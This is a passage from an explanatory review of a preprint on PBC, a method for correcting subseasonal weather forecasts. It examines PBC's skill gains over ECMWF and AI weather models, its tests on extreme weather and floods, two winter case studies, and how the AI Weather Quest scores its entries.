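| Raw ECMWF | Precipitation | 0.023 | Tripled | About 0.07 |
| Debiased ECMWF | Precipitation | Near 0 | Becomes positive | About 0.07 |

For temperature and pressure, the comparison that matters is with debiased ECMWF forecasts, since forecasting centres already debias. On the same assumption about weeks, PBC adds about 0.026 to the temperature score in both weeks, and a little under 0.02 to the pressure score. The percentage gains are higher in week 4 only because the debiased forecasts have less skill then.

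For temperature, debiased ECMWF forecasts score 0.10 in week 3 and 0.07 in week 4. PBC raises the week 4 score to about 0.10, a gain equivalent to almost a week of lead time. For pressure, PBC closes less than half of the gap between the week 3 and week 4 scores.

The change in any single forecast is much less striking. Take a well-calibrated forecast that leans evenly towards warmth, like the one used earlier to explain the score. At an RPSS of 0.10, it gives the top quintile a probability of about 31%. At 0.126, it gives about 32.5%. An energy trader or a water manager who acts on many such forecasts could benefit from this, but someone who looks at one forecast would hardly see the difference. (Some real weeks would change more than this and others less, and part of PBC's gain comes from removing false confidence.)

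Percentage gains also depend heavily on the baseline. An earlier workshop abstract, *Bridging the "Predictability Desert"*, reported that PBC improved on ECMWF by 70–80% for precipitation and by over 200% for temperature and pressure, but didn't specify which version of the ECMWF forecasts it used as the baseline. The temperature and pressure figures cannot refer to debiased ECMWF as the preprint later scored it. They can't easily refer to the raw forecasts either, because a percentage gain has no clear meaning when the starting score is negative. The abstract's tests must have differed in some way from the preprint's.

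Global warming accounts for some of the temperature skill, with or without PBC, because the quintile limits come from a 20-year record whose midpoint is about ten years before the target week. If a place has since warmed by 0.15 standard deviations of its weekly temperature, and those temperatures follow a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only about this warming would score about 0.01. With warming of 0.4 standard deviations, the score would be about 0.09, close to debiased ECMWF's global average in week 3. Weekly temperatures vary less in the tropics than at higher latitudes, so the same warming equals more standard deviations there.

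Debiased ECMWF also gains skill from the warming trend, because its runs start from today's warmer oceans and land. PBC's gain therefore cannot come simply from the trend. But PBC could still be correcting slight errors in the model's trend, and none of the baselines is a climatology adjusted for warming. Such a baseline would be easy to produce and would show how much of the temperature skill comes from forecasting the particular week rather than the trend.

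Guan and colleagues also mapped the systematic errors that remained in the probabilities. PBC reduced these errors more than standard debiasing did for temperature and precipitation. For pressure, they report a substantial reduction from the raw forecasts but do not claim an advantage over debiasing. If debiasing already removes most of the average pressure error, much of PBC's gain there probably comes from Persistence++, which weights the forecast better.

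### Why precipitation is different

PBC scored about 0.07 for precipitation, compared with 0.023 for raw ECMWF and close to zero for debiased ECMWF. Its gain over debiased ECMWF was larger for precipitation than for the other two variables. PBC's precipitation score is about the same as debiased ECMWF's score for temperature in week 4.

Oddly, the raw forecasts beat the debiased ones, even though debiasing helps so much with temperature and pressure. A likely reason is how the score treats places where it often doesn't rain.

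Suppose that more than a fifth of past weeks in some cell and season were completely dry. The lowest quintile limit is then zero. Rainfall can't be negative, so no week ever falls below that limit, and the outcome $O(1)$ is always 0. The raw forecast counts members below zero, finds none, and also gives 0. Climatology still gives 20% and adds $0.2^2=0.04$ to its error every week. If the forecaster knows nothing else and uses 40, 60 and 80% for the other three limits, the average errors are

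$$\mathrm{RPS}_{\text{forecast}}=0+0.24+0.24+0.16=0.64,\qquad \mathrm{RPS}_{\text{climatology}}=0.04+0.24+0.24+0.16=0.68.$$

A forecast with no information about the coming week has an RPSS of 1 − 0.64/0.68, or about 0.06. If the three lowest limits are all zero, its RPSS is 0.78 by the same reasoning. The preprint's exclusion rule removes only cells where the fourth limit is also zero.

Debiased ECMWF can lose this advantage because it uses the model's own limits. If the model produces a trace of drizzle in weeks that are actually dry, its lowest limit is slightly above zero, and the forecast probability returns to about 20%. PBC uses the observed limits for ECMWF's precipitation forecasts, so it can keep the advantage. This may be why the observed limits worked better for precipitation.

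It is hard to tell how much of the 0.023 or the 0.07 comes from dry places. Totals of exactly zero are less common for a cell 165 kilometres wide than for a single rain gauge. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), the technical paper on ECMWF's AI model, warns that in its own precipitation results, several of the regions with significant gains normally get very little rain, which can inflate relative scores.

Dry places cannot be the whole explanation, though, because PBC beat debiased ECMWF for precipitation in 98% of cells, many of them in climates where a completely dry week is rare. A global score without the cells whose lowest limit is zero would still be useful, since those cells could account for a good part of the average.

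### Where and when the gains occur

PBC improved on debiased ECMWF in 98% of grid cells for precipitation, 91–92% for temperature and 89–91% for pressure, so the global average does not depend on a few regions where PBC does exceptionally well. These percentages don't measure the size of the gain, since an improvement of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.1.

The shares of grid cells that improved are also weaker statistical evidence than they appear, because neighbouring cells have much the same weather. A high-pressure system 2,500 kilometres across covers some 250 cells at middle latitudes, so improvement in 98% of cells is far from thousands of independent successes. If PBC made no real difference, about half of the cells would be expected to improve by chance, but the share in any one test could be well above or below half because whole regions would improve or worsen together. Shares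 of around 90% or more over nine years are still hard to attribute to chance.

Pressure forecasts did not improve in about one cell in ten, or roughly 3,000 cells. Users there might do better with ECMWF's ordinary debiased forecast if the local difference is stable from year to year, but that is difficult to establish for a single cell from nine years of noisy scores.

PBC beat both raw and debiased ECMWF in every season. Each season had 232 to 237 target dates, so none of these comparisons relies on a small sample. Guan and colleagues also report gains when they divide the world into large rectangular regions, but some of these gains are significant against only one of the two baselines. Regional scores average over less area and so vary more by chance, which makes the evidence for PBC weaker in any one region than for the world as a whole.

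### AIFS-SUBS

ECMWF's subseasonal AI model, AIFS-SUBS, is a useful test of bias correction because its errors come from a different source. A dynamical model's errors come from faults in its equations and approximations, while AIFS-SUBS is a neural network that learned from ERA5 how the atmosphere changes from one day to the next. It predicts tomorrow's atmospheric state from today's and yesterday's, then uses that prediction as input for the next step. To produce an ensemble, it adds different random noise inside the network for each member.

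ECMWF's researchers adapted the model from one for shorter ranges. They lengthened the time step to 24 hours, so a forecast to the end of week 4 takes 32 steps instead of the 128 needed with six-hour steps. Each step adds some error, so taking fewer steps gives errors less chance to accumulate. They also added levels in the stratosphere and a variable for heat radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere, which helps to track the tropical cloud of the MJO.

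One version received extra training on ECMWF's operational analyses, which are its routine estimates of the current weather. The other, AIFS-SUBS-ERA5, was trained only on ERA5. PBC's tests appear to use this version.

The researchers kept 2007–2011 out of the training data and tested both versions on those years. Across weeks 2 to 6, *AIFS-SUBS* reports probabilistic skill similar to that of ECMWF's dynamical model, with smaller systematic errors. The AI model predicted the cloud component of the MJO with useful skill for 33 days, compared with 25 for the dynamical model. In forecasts that started on 13 January 2009, half of the AI model's ensemble members predicted the breakdown of the stratospheric polar vortex later that month, and none of the dynamical model's did.

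The five years included few MJO events and only four such breakdowns, so the researchers treat these gains with caution. The AI model has no ocean or land component, although much of the predictability at this range comes from slow changes in the ocean and on land. This may be why it did significantly worse than the dynamical model over the tropical Pacific in real-time forecasts from August 2025 to February 2026. The two models had similar average scores over those 29 weeks, but the dynamical model was better for temperature, and the AI model was better for precipitation in week 3.

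The AI model uses about 200 times less energy per forecast, which would allow much larger ensembles. ECMWF now uses it for experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead, according to the 4 December news article *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026).

To test PBC, Guan and colleagues ran 100-member AIFS-SUBS forecasts starting on every odd-numbered date in 2025 except the 31sts, 179 in all. PBC doubled the model's mean RPSS from 0.03 to about 0.06. According to the first version of the preprint, PBC tripled skill for week 4 temperature and week 3 precipitation and doubled it for week 4 pressure.

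PBC raises RPSS by nearly the same amount for AIFS-SUBS (0.03) as for ECMWF's temperature forecasts (about 0.026), although the first gain doubles the model's skill and the second is a 26–37% improvement over debiased ECMWF. With the even tilt used above, a rise in RPSS from 0.03 to 0.06 increases the top quintile's probability in a warm-leaning week from about 26% to between 28 and 29%.

The corrected AI model's skill is not especially high compared with the other tests. Debiased ECMWF's scores for 2016–2024 average a little under 0.06 across the three variables, about the same as AIFS-SUBS with PBC in 2025. The years differ, and 2025 may have been harder to predict, but "doubled" does not mean that the corrected AI model overtook everything else.

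The way Guan and colleagues debiased AIFS-SUBS may have made the baseline slightly too weak. They say the model's quintile limits came from ten-member hindcasts for the same calendar date in each of the previous 20 years, or 200 simulated weeks. In the real-time evaluation in *AIFS-SUBS*, ECMWF's researchers used hindcasts from five neighbouring dates, which gives 1,000 weeks. Limits from fewer weeks are less precise, which lowers RPSS. If the simulated weeks were independent, the loss would be about 1/200, or 0.005, with 200 weeks and 0.001 with 1,000. The ten members for each year share that year's slow influences, so the real loss is probably larger. It is small compared with a gain of 0.03, but it is a noticeable fraction of a baseline score of 0.03.

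The same issue applies to precipitation. The AIFS-SUBS baseline uses the model's own limits and can lose the free points in dry places, while the Debias++ half of PBC uses the observed limits and can recover them. This difference could explain part of the tripling in week 3.

### PoET

PoET is a large neural network that corrects ECMWF's ensemble, so in this test PBC was correcting forecasts that PoET had already corrected. The preprint's version of PoET extends a model for shorter-range forecasts. It takes weekly averages and totals of all the variables in the archive, plus fixed information such as terrain, soil and vegetation. It corrects the ensemble members together, so it can also adjust their spread.

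Its developers used 2023 hindcasts to choose between versions. A network that predicted many variables together worked well for temperature and pressure, but one trained on precipitation alone gave better precipitation forecasts. They used 2024 as the test year, with 104 target dates for week 3 and 107 for week 4.

PoET had already improved on ECMWF, and PBC improved every target further, by 68–98% for precipitation, 15–23% for pressure and 5–7% for temperature. The uncorrected systems in these tests mostly scored below about 0.19, and a 7% gain on a score of 0.19 would add only 0.013. If the starting score for precipitation were 0.03, the gain would be 0.02 to 0.03, so the largest percentage gain may again be modest in absolute terms.

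PBC improved on debiased ECMWF temperature forecasts by 26–37% over nine years, but on PoET's by only 5–7% in 2024. The years differ, but PoET had probably already fixed most of the temperature errors that PBC can fix. A centre that already runs a good neural correction is therefore likely to gain less from PBC than the ECMWF results suggest, at least for temperature. PoET seems to have left much more to correct in precipitation forecasts.

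Because 2024 was record warm, climatology also did badly on temperature that year, and any forecast that leaned warm got a higher RPSS. PoET's scores for 2024 are therefore not directly comparable with ECMWF's average for 2016–2024.

The test did not fully reproduce real-time conditions, because PoET was trained on hindcasts that ECMWF issued throughout 2024. In real time, a model used for a January forecast could not have been trained on hindcasts issued that December. The hindcasts cover earlier years, so the training data did not include the weather PoET had to predict. However, the data matched the version of ECMWF's model that PoET was correcting unusually well.

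### FuXi-S2S

FuXi-S2S is a deep-learning model that forecasts up to 42 days ahead. Its developers reported in 2024 that it outperformed ECMWF's ensemble at subseasonal ranges. Guan and colleagues used it without PBC as a benchmark, to test whether a corrected dynamical model could beat a leading AI model.

Over 2017–2021, PBC-ECMWF had the higher RPSS in 99–100% of grid cells for temperature, 97–99% for precipitation and 96–100% for pressure.

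The two sets of forecasts were mostly for different dates. PBC-ECMWF had 522 target dates, all Mondays and Fridays. FuXi-S2S had 514, on days that changed almost every year, such as Wednesdays and Saturdays in 2018 and Thursdays and Sundays in 2019. The sets share at most 68 dates, on Fridays in 2017 and during about eight weeks in early 2020, so they can't be compared week by week over the whole period. But both have about two forecasts a week through the same five years, so they sample nearly the same weather, and the mismatch is very unlikely to have produced such a one-sided result.

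A more serious difference is that PBC was retrained every day on weather data up to the forecast date, while FuXi-S2S had no training data after 2016. Its quintile limits come from hindcasts for 2002–2016, years that were in its training data. As with AIFS-SUBS, this overlap can make standard debiasing less effective.

The test therefore shows that ECMWF's ensemble with PBC beats FuXi-S2S with ordinary debiasing. To decide which model has more signal, one would need to test FuXi-S2S with PBC too. The real-time forecasts from August 2025 to February 2026 also suggest that FuXi-S2S should not be dismissed. Its average score was significantly below that of AIFS-SUBS-ERA5, but *AIFS-SUBS* reports that FuXi-S2S had the highest precipitation score in both weeks in a comparison that included ECMWF's dynamical model but not PBC.

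### How far a replay can be trusted

A major advantage of testing on past forecasts is the large sample. The ECMWF test has as many target dates as a forecaster starting today would collect in nine years. Over a single season, a few predictable weeks can determine which system looks best, but over nine years their influence mostly averages out.

The test's main weakness is that daily retraining does not update some of PBC's design choices. Several of the researchers had already tested PBC's predecessor on US forecasts for 2018–2021, which fall within the test period. If those results influenced these design choices, the test scores are a little too high.

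This effect is likely to be larger in a shorter test. If the researchers had tried ten equally good versions of the method, and chance alone made their nine-year scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.002, the best version would look about 0.003 better than it really was. That is small compared with gains of 0.02 to 0.07. In a one-year test, the chance differences would be about three times as large, so the best version would look almost 0.01 better. That is close to the maximum PBC could have added to PoET's temperature score.

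PBC had few settings to tune, which counts in its favour. Guan and colleagues used the same 20 years and the same three windows for every input model, so they did not fit those settings to 2024 or 2025 separately. Only the type of quintile limit in Persistence++ varied between models and variables.

The single test years are a bigger concern for AIFS-SUBS and PoET. The 179 forecasts for 2025 start two days apart, so consecutive target weeks share five of their seven days, and the year contains only about 52 separate weeks. For influences that last for months, such as El Niño or a large area of dry soil, one year is closer to a single observation. A block bootstrap cannot correct for this because it only resamples the weeks that occurred.

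Adding more test years would be easy for a dynamical model but not for these two. The years 2007–2011 were left out of the AIFS-SUBS training data and could be used for testing, but *AIFS-SUBS* points out that the model was trained on the years on both sides and may have learned about the climate in between. PoET has a similar problem because its developers used weather up to 2023 to build it. For both models, new test data can only come from weather after training ended.

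## Tests on extreme weather and on single events

The scores so far are based on dividing past weeks into fifths. A week in the top fifth is not very unusual, since each place has about ten a year. Guan and colleagues also tested PBC on weeks with much rarer weather and on weeks in which floods began. PBC clearly improved forecasts of the rare weeks. The flood results also favour PBC but are harder to interpret. The researchers have also publicised two winter events as successes, but these are best read as illustrations.

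### Scoring rare weeks

Guan and colleagues count a week as an extreme high if its value is above the 95th percentile of past weeks for that place and time of year, and as an extreme low if it is below the 5th. Each kind should occur in about one week in 20. The first version of their preprint used the top and bottom fifths instead.

These limits are based on little data. If they come from the same 100 past values as the quintiles, only five values lie beyond each limit. Each year contributes five values from overlapping weeks, so a single hot spell could account for all five values above the upper limit.

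The Brier skill score (BSS) compares the forecast probability $p$ of an extreme week with the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the extreme occurs and 0 if it does not:

$$\mathrm{BSS}=1-\frac{\sum (p-o)^2}{\sum (0.05-o)^2}.$$

As with RPSS, the sums run over weeks and area-weighted grid cells. Climatology always gives the extreme a probability of 5% and scores 0.

Suppose a forecaster raises the probability of an extreme from 5% to 20%. The squared error falls from 0.9025 to 0.64 if the extreme occurs and rises from 0.0025 to 0.04 if it does not. The possible gain is seven times the possible loss, so the higher probability reduces the average error if the extreme occurs more than one time in eight. A forecaster who issues such warnings too often will still lose skill, because ordinary weeks are much more common than extreme ones.

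### Results over nine years

The main test again covers ECMWF forecasts for 2016–2024. The table gives the week 3 results, with the last column calculated from the rounded figures before it.

| Extreme, week 3 | BSS of debiased ECMWF | Change with PBC | BSS with PBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature | 0.07 | +51% | About 0.11 |
| High pressure | 0.05 | +39% | About 0.07 |
| Heavy rain and the low extremes | No skill | Becomes positive | Above 0 |

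Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster gives extreme heat a high probability in one week out of ten and a low probability in the other nine. To score 0.07, the forecaster would need to give about 22% in the high-risk weeks and 3% in the rest. To score 0.106, the high-risk figure would need to be about 26%. This temperature gain is useful to someone who has to decide many times whether to prepare for heat, but even at the higher score, roughly three out of four high-risk weeks would have no extreme heat.

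Warming contributes to the high-temperature score, as it does to the ordinary score. If a place has warmed by 0.4 standard deviations relative to the 20-year record, weeks above the old 95th percentile now occur about 11% of the time. A forecaster who always forecast an 11% chance would score about 0.03. Warming affects the starting score of 0.07 more than PBC's gain over it.

The heavy-rain result is in one way better evidence than the ordinary precipitation score, because its positive score cannot come from points earned without skill in dry places. Guan and colleagues exclude the driest cells, and the limit for extreme rain is above zero in all the others.

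In week 4, PBC also beat debiased ECMWF on extremes in 96% of grid cells for precipitation, 90% for pressure and 85% for temperature. These shares are close to those for ordinary forecasts, although the share for temperature is somewhat lower. Each cell has only about 47 extreme weeks of each kind among its 939 target weeks, and many of those overlap, so the result for any one place is uncertain.

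The first version of the preprint used a looser definition of extremes, covering events that happen ten times a year rather than two or three. It reported week 4 gains over debiased ECMWF of 44–54% for temperature, 35–95% for pressure and over 100% for precipitation. PBC therefore kept its advantage when the definition was narrowed to rarer events.

Judah Cohen told Gizmodo that earlier bias corrections had made forecasts of extreme weather worse, according to MIT News' *Forget the 10-Day Forecast. AI Just Improved Extreme Weather Warnings*. He may have had other methods in mind, because standard debiasing improved such forecasts for temperature and pressure. In the first version's week 4 results, it raised the skill of forecasts of the lowest and highest fifths from negative to positive for both variables. His remark is more plausible for precipitation, where debiasing lowered ECMWF's ordinary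 score.

### The flood test

Guan and colleagues took the events for their flood test from the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System (GDACS), an international catalogue that grades disasters green, orange or red. They searched it for floods from January 2016 to May 2026. They then drew a box of 20 by 20 degrees around each flood's centre and scored the forecast probability of extreme rain in every cell of the box for the seven days beginning on the flood's start date.

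The test covered 2,435 floods for week 3 and 2,428 for week 4, including 88 severe floods (orange or red) at each range. The raw ECMWF forecasts had a BSS of 0.04–0.06, and PBC raised it by 76–92%, to roughly 0.08–0.11. For severe floods, the gain was 86–150%.

The sample overrepresents recent years. Until July 2023, it included only floods that began on a Monday or a Friday, the days on which the target weeks begin. After that, it included floods that began on any day. If floods were equally common throughout, more than half of the sample would come from the last three years.

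The floods are also not fully independent. Two floods in neighbouring countries in the same monsoon week have boxes that largely overlap, so the test scores much of the same forecast twice. Guan and colleagues resampled floods individually, as if they were independent, instead of using a block bootstrap here. Their test therefore probably understates the uncertainty, especially for the 88 severe floods.

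The test measures rain over a very large region. Near the equator, a box of this size is about 2,200 kilometres across and larger in area than India. A box centred on Valencia would reach from Paris to the Algerian Sahara. The flooded valley might fill one of its nearly 200 cells, so a forecast could score well by getting the rain right elsewhere in the box.

Heavy rain and flooding also do not always coincide, because river flooding depends on how wet the ground already is, on snowmelt and dams, and on rain upstream. If most of the rain fell in the days before the flood's recorded start, the scored week would not include it. A large box is a sensible choice for rain forecasts at this range, because no model can predict four weeks ahead which valley will get the heaviest rain. But a flood forecast would need a river model, and the test did not include one.

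### The problem with scoring only flood weeks

The flood test is also limited because it includes only weeks in which a flood began. It leaves out most weeks without heavy rain, when a forecaster who always exaggerates the chance of heavy rain would score poorly.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes in which a third of the variation was predictable. The "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and stated the remaining uncertainty correctly. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution, much like climatology. The "extremist" had the same information as the perfect forecaster but shifted every forecast up by 2.5 standard deviations. The error score is a continuous version of the RPS, so lower is better.

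| Forecaster | Error over all cases | Error when the outcome was in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist ranked first when judged only on extreme outcomes, although it was by far the worst over all cases. This misranking arises when predictability is weak, as it normally is three or four weeks ahead. When most of the variation was predictable, the ranking stayed correct even on the extreme cases.

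*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), a paper prompted by *Forecaster's Dilemma*, points out that even a well-calibrated forecast appears too mild when it is evaluated only on extreme events.

The flood test is a weaker case of the same problem, because it selects weeks by flooding and scores them on rain. Many cells in a box will not have had extreme rain, and those cells still penalise exaggeration. The effect can nevertheless be as large as the scores themselves. Suppose that extreme rain occurs in 15% of the cells in flood boxes, compared with 5% in all weeks. A forecaster with no information who always gives 10% would score −0.05 over all weeks and +0.05 in the flood test. That is about what raw ECMWF scored. (The 15% is invented, and the real figure could be higher or lower.)

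Such scores also depend heavily on the test's set-up. The first version's flood test covered 2022–2024 and counted rain in the top fifth, and the raw forecasts usually scored below zero. With the stricter limit and more years, they score above zero, so the level of either score means little.

PBC's gain over the raw forecasts is more informative, but selecting flood weeks can distort that too. If the raw model gives extreme rain too low a probability on average, PBC raises it, which improves scores more in flood weeks than in ordinary weeks. The flood test understates PBC's benefit when the raw probability is too high and PBC lowers it.

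Lerch and colleagues recommend scores that focus on the extreme part of the range but include every case. In their simulation, such scores again ranked the perfect forecaster first. The nine-year BSS is one such score, because it uses only the 5% limit but includes every week. On that measure, PBC added skill to forecasts of extreme rain that had none, so it cannot simply be predicting too much heavy rain.

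The global result does not show how large the gain is for floods. PBC could be well calibrated globally and still overpredict heavy rain in some flood-prone regions, although the improvement in 96% of cells in week 4 makes this unlikely to be widespread. Scoring the same boxes in all weeks, including those without floods, would test this directly. Guan and colleagues already have the forecasts and rainfall data to do so.

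### The cold in the eastern United States in December 2025

On 20 November 2025, the Microsoft-led team submitted a forecast to the AI Weather Quest from its competition model, MicroDuet, which averages PBC-ECMWF and PBC-PoET for temperature. The forecast indicated unusual cold in the eastern United States in week 4, 15–21 December. Guan and colleagues present this as an extreme event that MicroDuet predicted and debiased ECMWF missed.

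The forecast was public in advance. On 1 December, Dobkin (2025), in *Parts of the US could see ‘extreme’ cold*, quoted a November post on X in which Cohen said the team's model predicted that the largest area of likely extreme cold on Earth would be between the Canadian Plains and the US East Coast in the third week of December. Cohen also forecast temperatures 15 to 20 °F (8–11 °C) below average, according to Hudson Valley Post's *Most Extreme Cold on Earth Aiming Straight for New York Soon*.

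The week began with severe cold. FOX Weather reported in *Polar Vortex blankets eastern US with dangerous cold temperatures* that more than 50 million people faced single-digit Fahrenheit wind chills on Monday 15 December. Bluefield, West Virginia, fell to −1 °F (−18 °C), a record low for the date. Mild air then spread east, and on 19 December Burlington, Vermont, reached 63 °F (17 °C), a record high.

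The cold was moderate over the week as a whole. The US Department of Agriculture's *Weekly Weather and Crop Bulletin* (2025) covers 14–20 December, six days of which fall in the forecast week.

| City | Average temperature compared with normal, 14–20 December |
|---|---|
| Cleveland | −7 °F (−4 °C) |
| Washington | −6 °F (−3 °C) |
| Newark | −5 °F (−3 °C) |
| Boston | −2 °F (−1 °C) |
| Albany | −1 °F (−1 °C) |
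| Caribou, Maine | +4 °F (+2 °C) |

Parts of the eastern Corn Belt averaged as much as 10 °F below normal. These figures include 14 December, when Indianapolis and Cincinnati set record lows, but which was outside the forecast week. So the forecast was right about the direction of the departure from normal over much of the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic, and wrong about northern New England. Cohen's figure of 15 to 20 °F was much too large for the week as a whole. Some places probably had a week in their coldest fifth, but few probably reached the 5% limit that Guan and colleagues use for extremes elsewhere in the preprint.

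The worst of the cold in the Midwest came before the forecast period, which covered the end of a cold spell that had already lasted two weeks. Temperatures averaged 8 to 16 °F below normal over 1–15 December, according to the Midwestern Regional Climate Center's *December 2025 Overview*. The centre's summary for the week before the forecast period, *December 8-14, 2025*, shows much of Minnesota, Michigan and Wisconsin at least 10 °F below normal.

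Other models were also forecasting cold by the start of December. Climate Impact Company's *U.S. Week 2-4 Forecasts Stay Cold North Although Less Intense* (2025), a consultancy's outlook from 1 December, described every AI forecast for week 3 as cold or very cold across most of the eastern half of the country, and much colder than the operational models. The AI forecasts had 11 more days of information than MicroDuet's, so they do not match its achievement, but they suggest that ECMWF's dynamical model was fairly easy to beat in this case.

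### The January 2026 snowstorm

The team presented its second case in March 2026 at ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar*, which covered the competition's winter season. The slides map the probability that MicroDuet and AIFSgaia, one of ECMWF's AI models, gave to precipitation in the wettest fifth for 19–25 January, and they show the observed outcome alongside.

The slides give no issue date. On the competition's weekly schedule, a week 3 forecast for that week would have gone out on 1 January, and a week 4 forecast on 25 December. The team's conference abstract, *Bridging the "Predictability Desert"*, says the team shared forecasts of winter extremes in the eastern United States and Europe on social media in real time, but it does not identify the events. The evidence that this forecast was public beforehand is therefore weaker than for December.

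The storm arrived late in the week. USDA's *Weekly Weather and Crop Bulletin* describes remarkably quiet weather for most of that week, then sudden surges of moisture and bitterly cold air. If the storm had come a day or two later, much of the precipitation would have fallen in the following week, and the same forecast would have looked poor. MicroDuet also forecast only a raised chance of a wet week, which could equally have meant several days of steady rain instead of a snowstorm.

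The competition's organisers chose three winter cold spells of their own: Europe on 5–11 January, Eurasia on 12–18 January and North America on 19–25 January. They highlighted ECMWF's AIFS team as the best among purely data-driven systems, partly because one of its models, AIFShera, scored relatively well in all three cases. That category excludes MicroDuet, so this is not evidence against PBC. The North American case covers the same week as the snowstorm, but a different team was highlighted because the choice of variable and opponents was different.

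### Why two successes cannot give a hit rate

Calculating a hit rate requires the number of extreme events and the number of those that the forecasts warned of. A false-alarm rate also requires the number of warnings that no extreme event followed. The two cases don't provide these counts, and the team chose both cases after seeing the outcomes.

Impressive successes are easy to find in a large set of forecasts. The autumn and winter competition seasons together had 26 weeks. If a system with no skill picked one region at random each week and warned of an extreme with a 5% chance of occurring, it would have about a 74% chance of at least one correct warning. If it warned of an event in one of the outer fifths instead, it would be right about five times. MicroDuet mapped the whole world for three variables at two ranges every week, so there were far more forecasts in which to find a success.

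Even without selection, one event is weak evidence of which of two probability forecasts is better. If MicroDuet had given a 40% chance that a region's weekly temperature would fall in the coldest fifth, and ECMWF had given 20%, a week that cold would have been twice as likely under MicroDuet's forecast. Someone who began with even odds between the two systems should then move to 2 to 1 in favor of MicroDuet. The region's many grid cells add little evidence, because they all had the same cold spell.

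Choosing cases by the forecast is safer, since Lerch and colleagues note that this does not create the forecaster's dilemma. One could take every week in which MicroDuet gave at least a 40% chance that a region's temperature would fall in its coldest fifth, and count how often it did. If the forecasts are well calibrated, this should happen at least 40% of the time. A single region would probably have only a few such weeks in two seasons, so the count would need to cover many regions or several winters.

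## How the AI Weather Quest scored its entries

The MicroEnsemble team picked its two winter successes after seeing the outcomes. Teams in the AI Weather Quest cannot select results this way, because they submit forecasts every week before the weather happens and ECMWF scores all of them by the same rules. The first scoring year ran from 14 August 2025 to 12 August 2026. ECMWF has since added forecasts of tropical storms and the MJO, which did not count toward that year's results.

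### What a team could enter

Each week, a team could forecast the average temperature near the ground, the average sea-level pressure and the total precipitation for each of weeks 3 and 4. It could use up to three models, for a maximum of 18 forecasts a week, according to ECMWF's guide for participants. Each forecast consists of 145,200 probabilities, with five (one per quintile) at every point of a global grid of 121 latitudes and 240 longitudes.

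The competition offered no prize money and was open to any method involving AI or machine learning, including the correction of a dynamical model's output. ECMWF's *Terms and Conditions for the AI Weather Quest* (2026) bars teams from resubmitting forecasts from ECMWF or anyone else "without significant transformation". MicroDuet starts from ECMWF's ensemble but corrects its probabilities, so it is the kind of entry the rules allow.

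ECMWF split the year into four seasons of 13 weeks, and teams could join for any of them. It released the forecast files after each season.

| Season | Forecasts issued | Weather they covered | Files released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 14 August – 6 November 2025 | 1 September – 7 December | 15 December 2025 |
| Winter | 13 November 2025 – 5 February 2026 | 1 December – 8 March | 16 March 2026 |
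| Spring | 12 February – 7 May 2026 | 2 March – 7 June | 15 June 2026 |
| Summer | 14 May – 6 August 2026 | 1 June – 6 September | 14 September 2026 |

### From Thursday to the published score

MicroDuet's forecast of the December cold followed the normal schedule. It officially started at 00:00 UTC on Thursday 20 November 2025, which counted as day 1. The team had until the end of Sunday 23 November to upload it. On Monday, day 5, maps of all the week's entries went online. Week 3 ran from 8 to 14 December and week 4 from 15 to 21 December. Scores for both were due on Friday 26 December, day 37, which left time for ERA5T's delay of about five days.

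The upload window is long partly because some data arrive late. Teams may use any data timestamped up to midnight on Thursday, even if the data become available later (ECMWF, *Submitting Forecasts*). Dynamical forecasts arrive two days late, so a team that corrects ECMWF's Thursday run gets it on Saturday. In a first-year questionnaire, only MicroEnsemble reported having to work weekends because of this delay (ECMWF, *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results*, 2026).

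The rule was less clear at the start. In its March 2025 slides, *Enhancing sub-seasonal predictions with AI/ML* (2025), ECMWF told teams to use only data available before the submission window opened. Read literally, that would have excluded ECMWF's Thursday run, but MicroEnsemble's weekend work suggests that the more lenient version applied in practice.

The cut-off depends largely on trust. Teams keep their models private, so ECMWF cannot rerun an entry to check which data it used. A team that secretly used Sunday's weather would gain almost four extra days of data. Judging by how much debiased ECMWF's temperature score falls between weeks 3 and 4, that might add nearly 0.02 to the team's RPSS, about as much as PBC adds to ECMWF's pressure forecasts. There is no sign that any team did this.

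### How one week is scored

For each grid cell, ECMWF checks which quintile the ERA5T value fell in and calculates the RPS of the five submitted probabilities. The quintile limits come from 100 past weekly values in ERA5, chosen as in Guan and colleagues' tests. The reference period moves forward each year, so climatology always refers to the most recent 20 years.

Each grid cell is weighted by its area. Cells get narrower towards the poles, so a cell at 60° north has half the weight of one at the equator. Pressure counts in every cell, so half the weight in its score comes from within 30 degrees of the equator. Temperature and precipitation count only in cells that are at least half land.

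That threshold was 80% when ECMWF launched the competition. Joshua Talib, its scientific lead, lowered it before the first season because Canada's many lakes left too few cells to score in North America. The change barely affects global scores. The RPSS moved by less than 0.005 for two test forecasts that Lu discussed in the ECMWF forum thread *Question about RPSS Evaluation*.

For precipitation, ECMWF also leaves out the driest cells, using the same rule as Guan and colleagues. Here too, a forecaster can earn points in the remaining fairly dry cells without skill.

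ECMWF calculates a separate RPSS for each variable and period, then averages the three variables' scores with equal weight to get one overall score per period. A model that scores 0.10 for temperature, 0.08 for pressure and −0.06 for precipitation averages 0.04. Submitting a flat 20% for every quintile of precipitation would have scored zero for that variable and raised the average to 0.06. A team can always score zero this way, so a negative score means that its forecast was worse than giving every quintile the same probability.

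### From 13 weeks to one season score

There are two obvious ways to combine the weekly results. One is to average the weekly RPSS values. The other is to add up the errors first and calculate a single RPSS from the totals:

$$\mathrm{RPSS}_{\text{season}}=1-\frac{\sum_t E_t}{\sum_t C_t},$$

where $E_t$ is the forecast's error in week $t$ and $C_t$ is climatology's. The results can differ noticeably, as in this example with two weeks:

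| | Forecast error | Climatology's error | RPSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Week B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Average of the two weekly scores | | | 0.125 |
| Score from the totals | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.10 |

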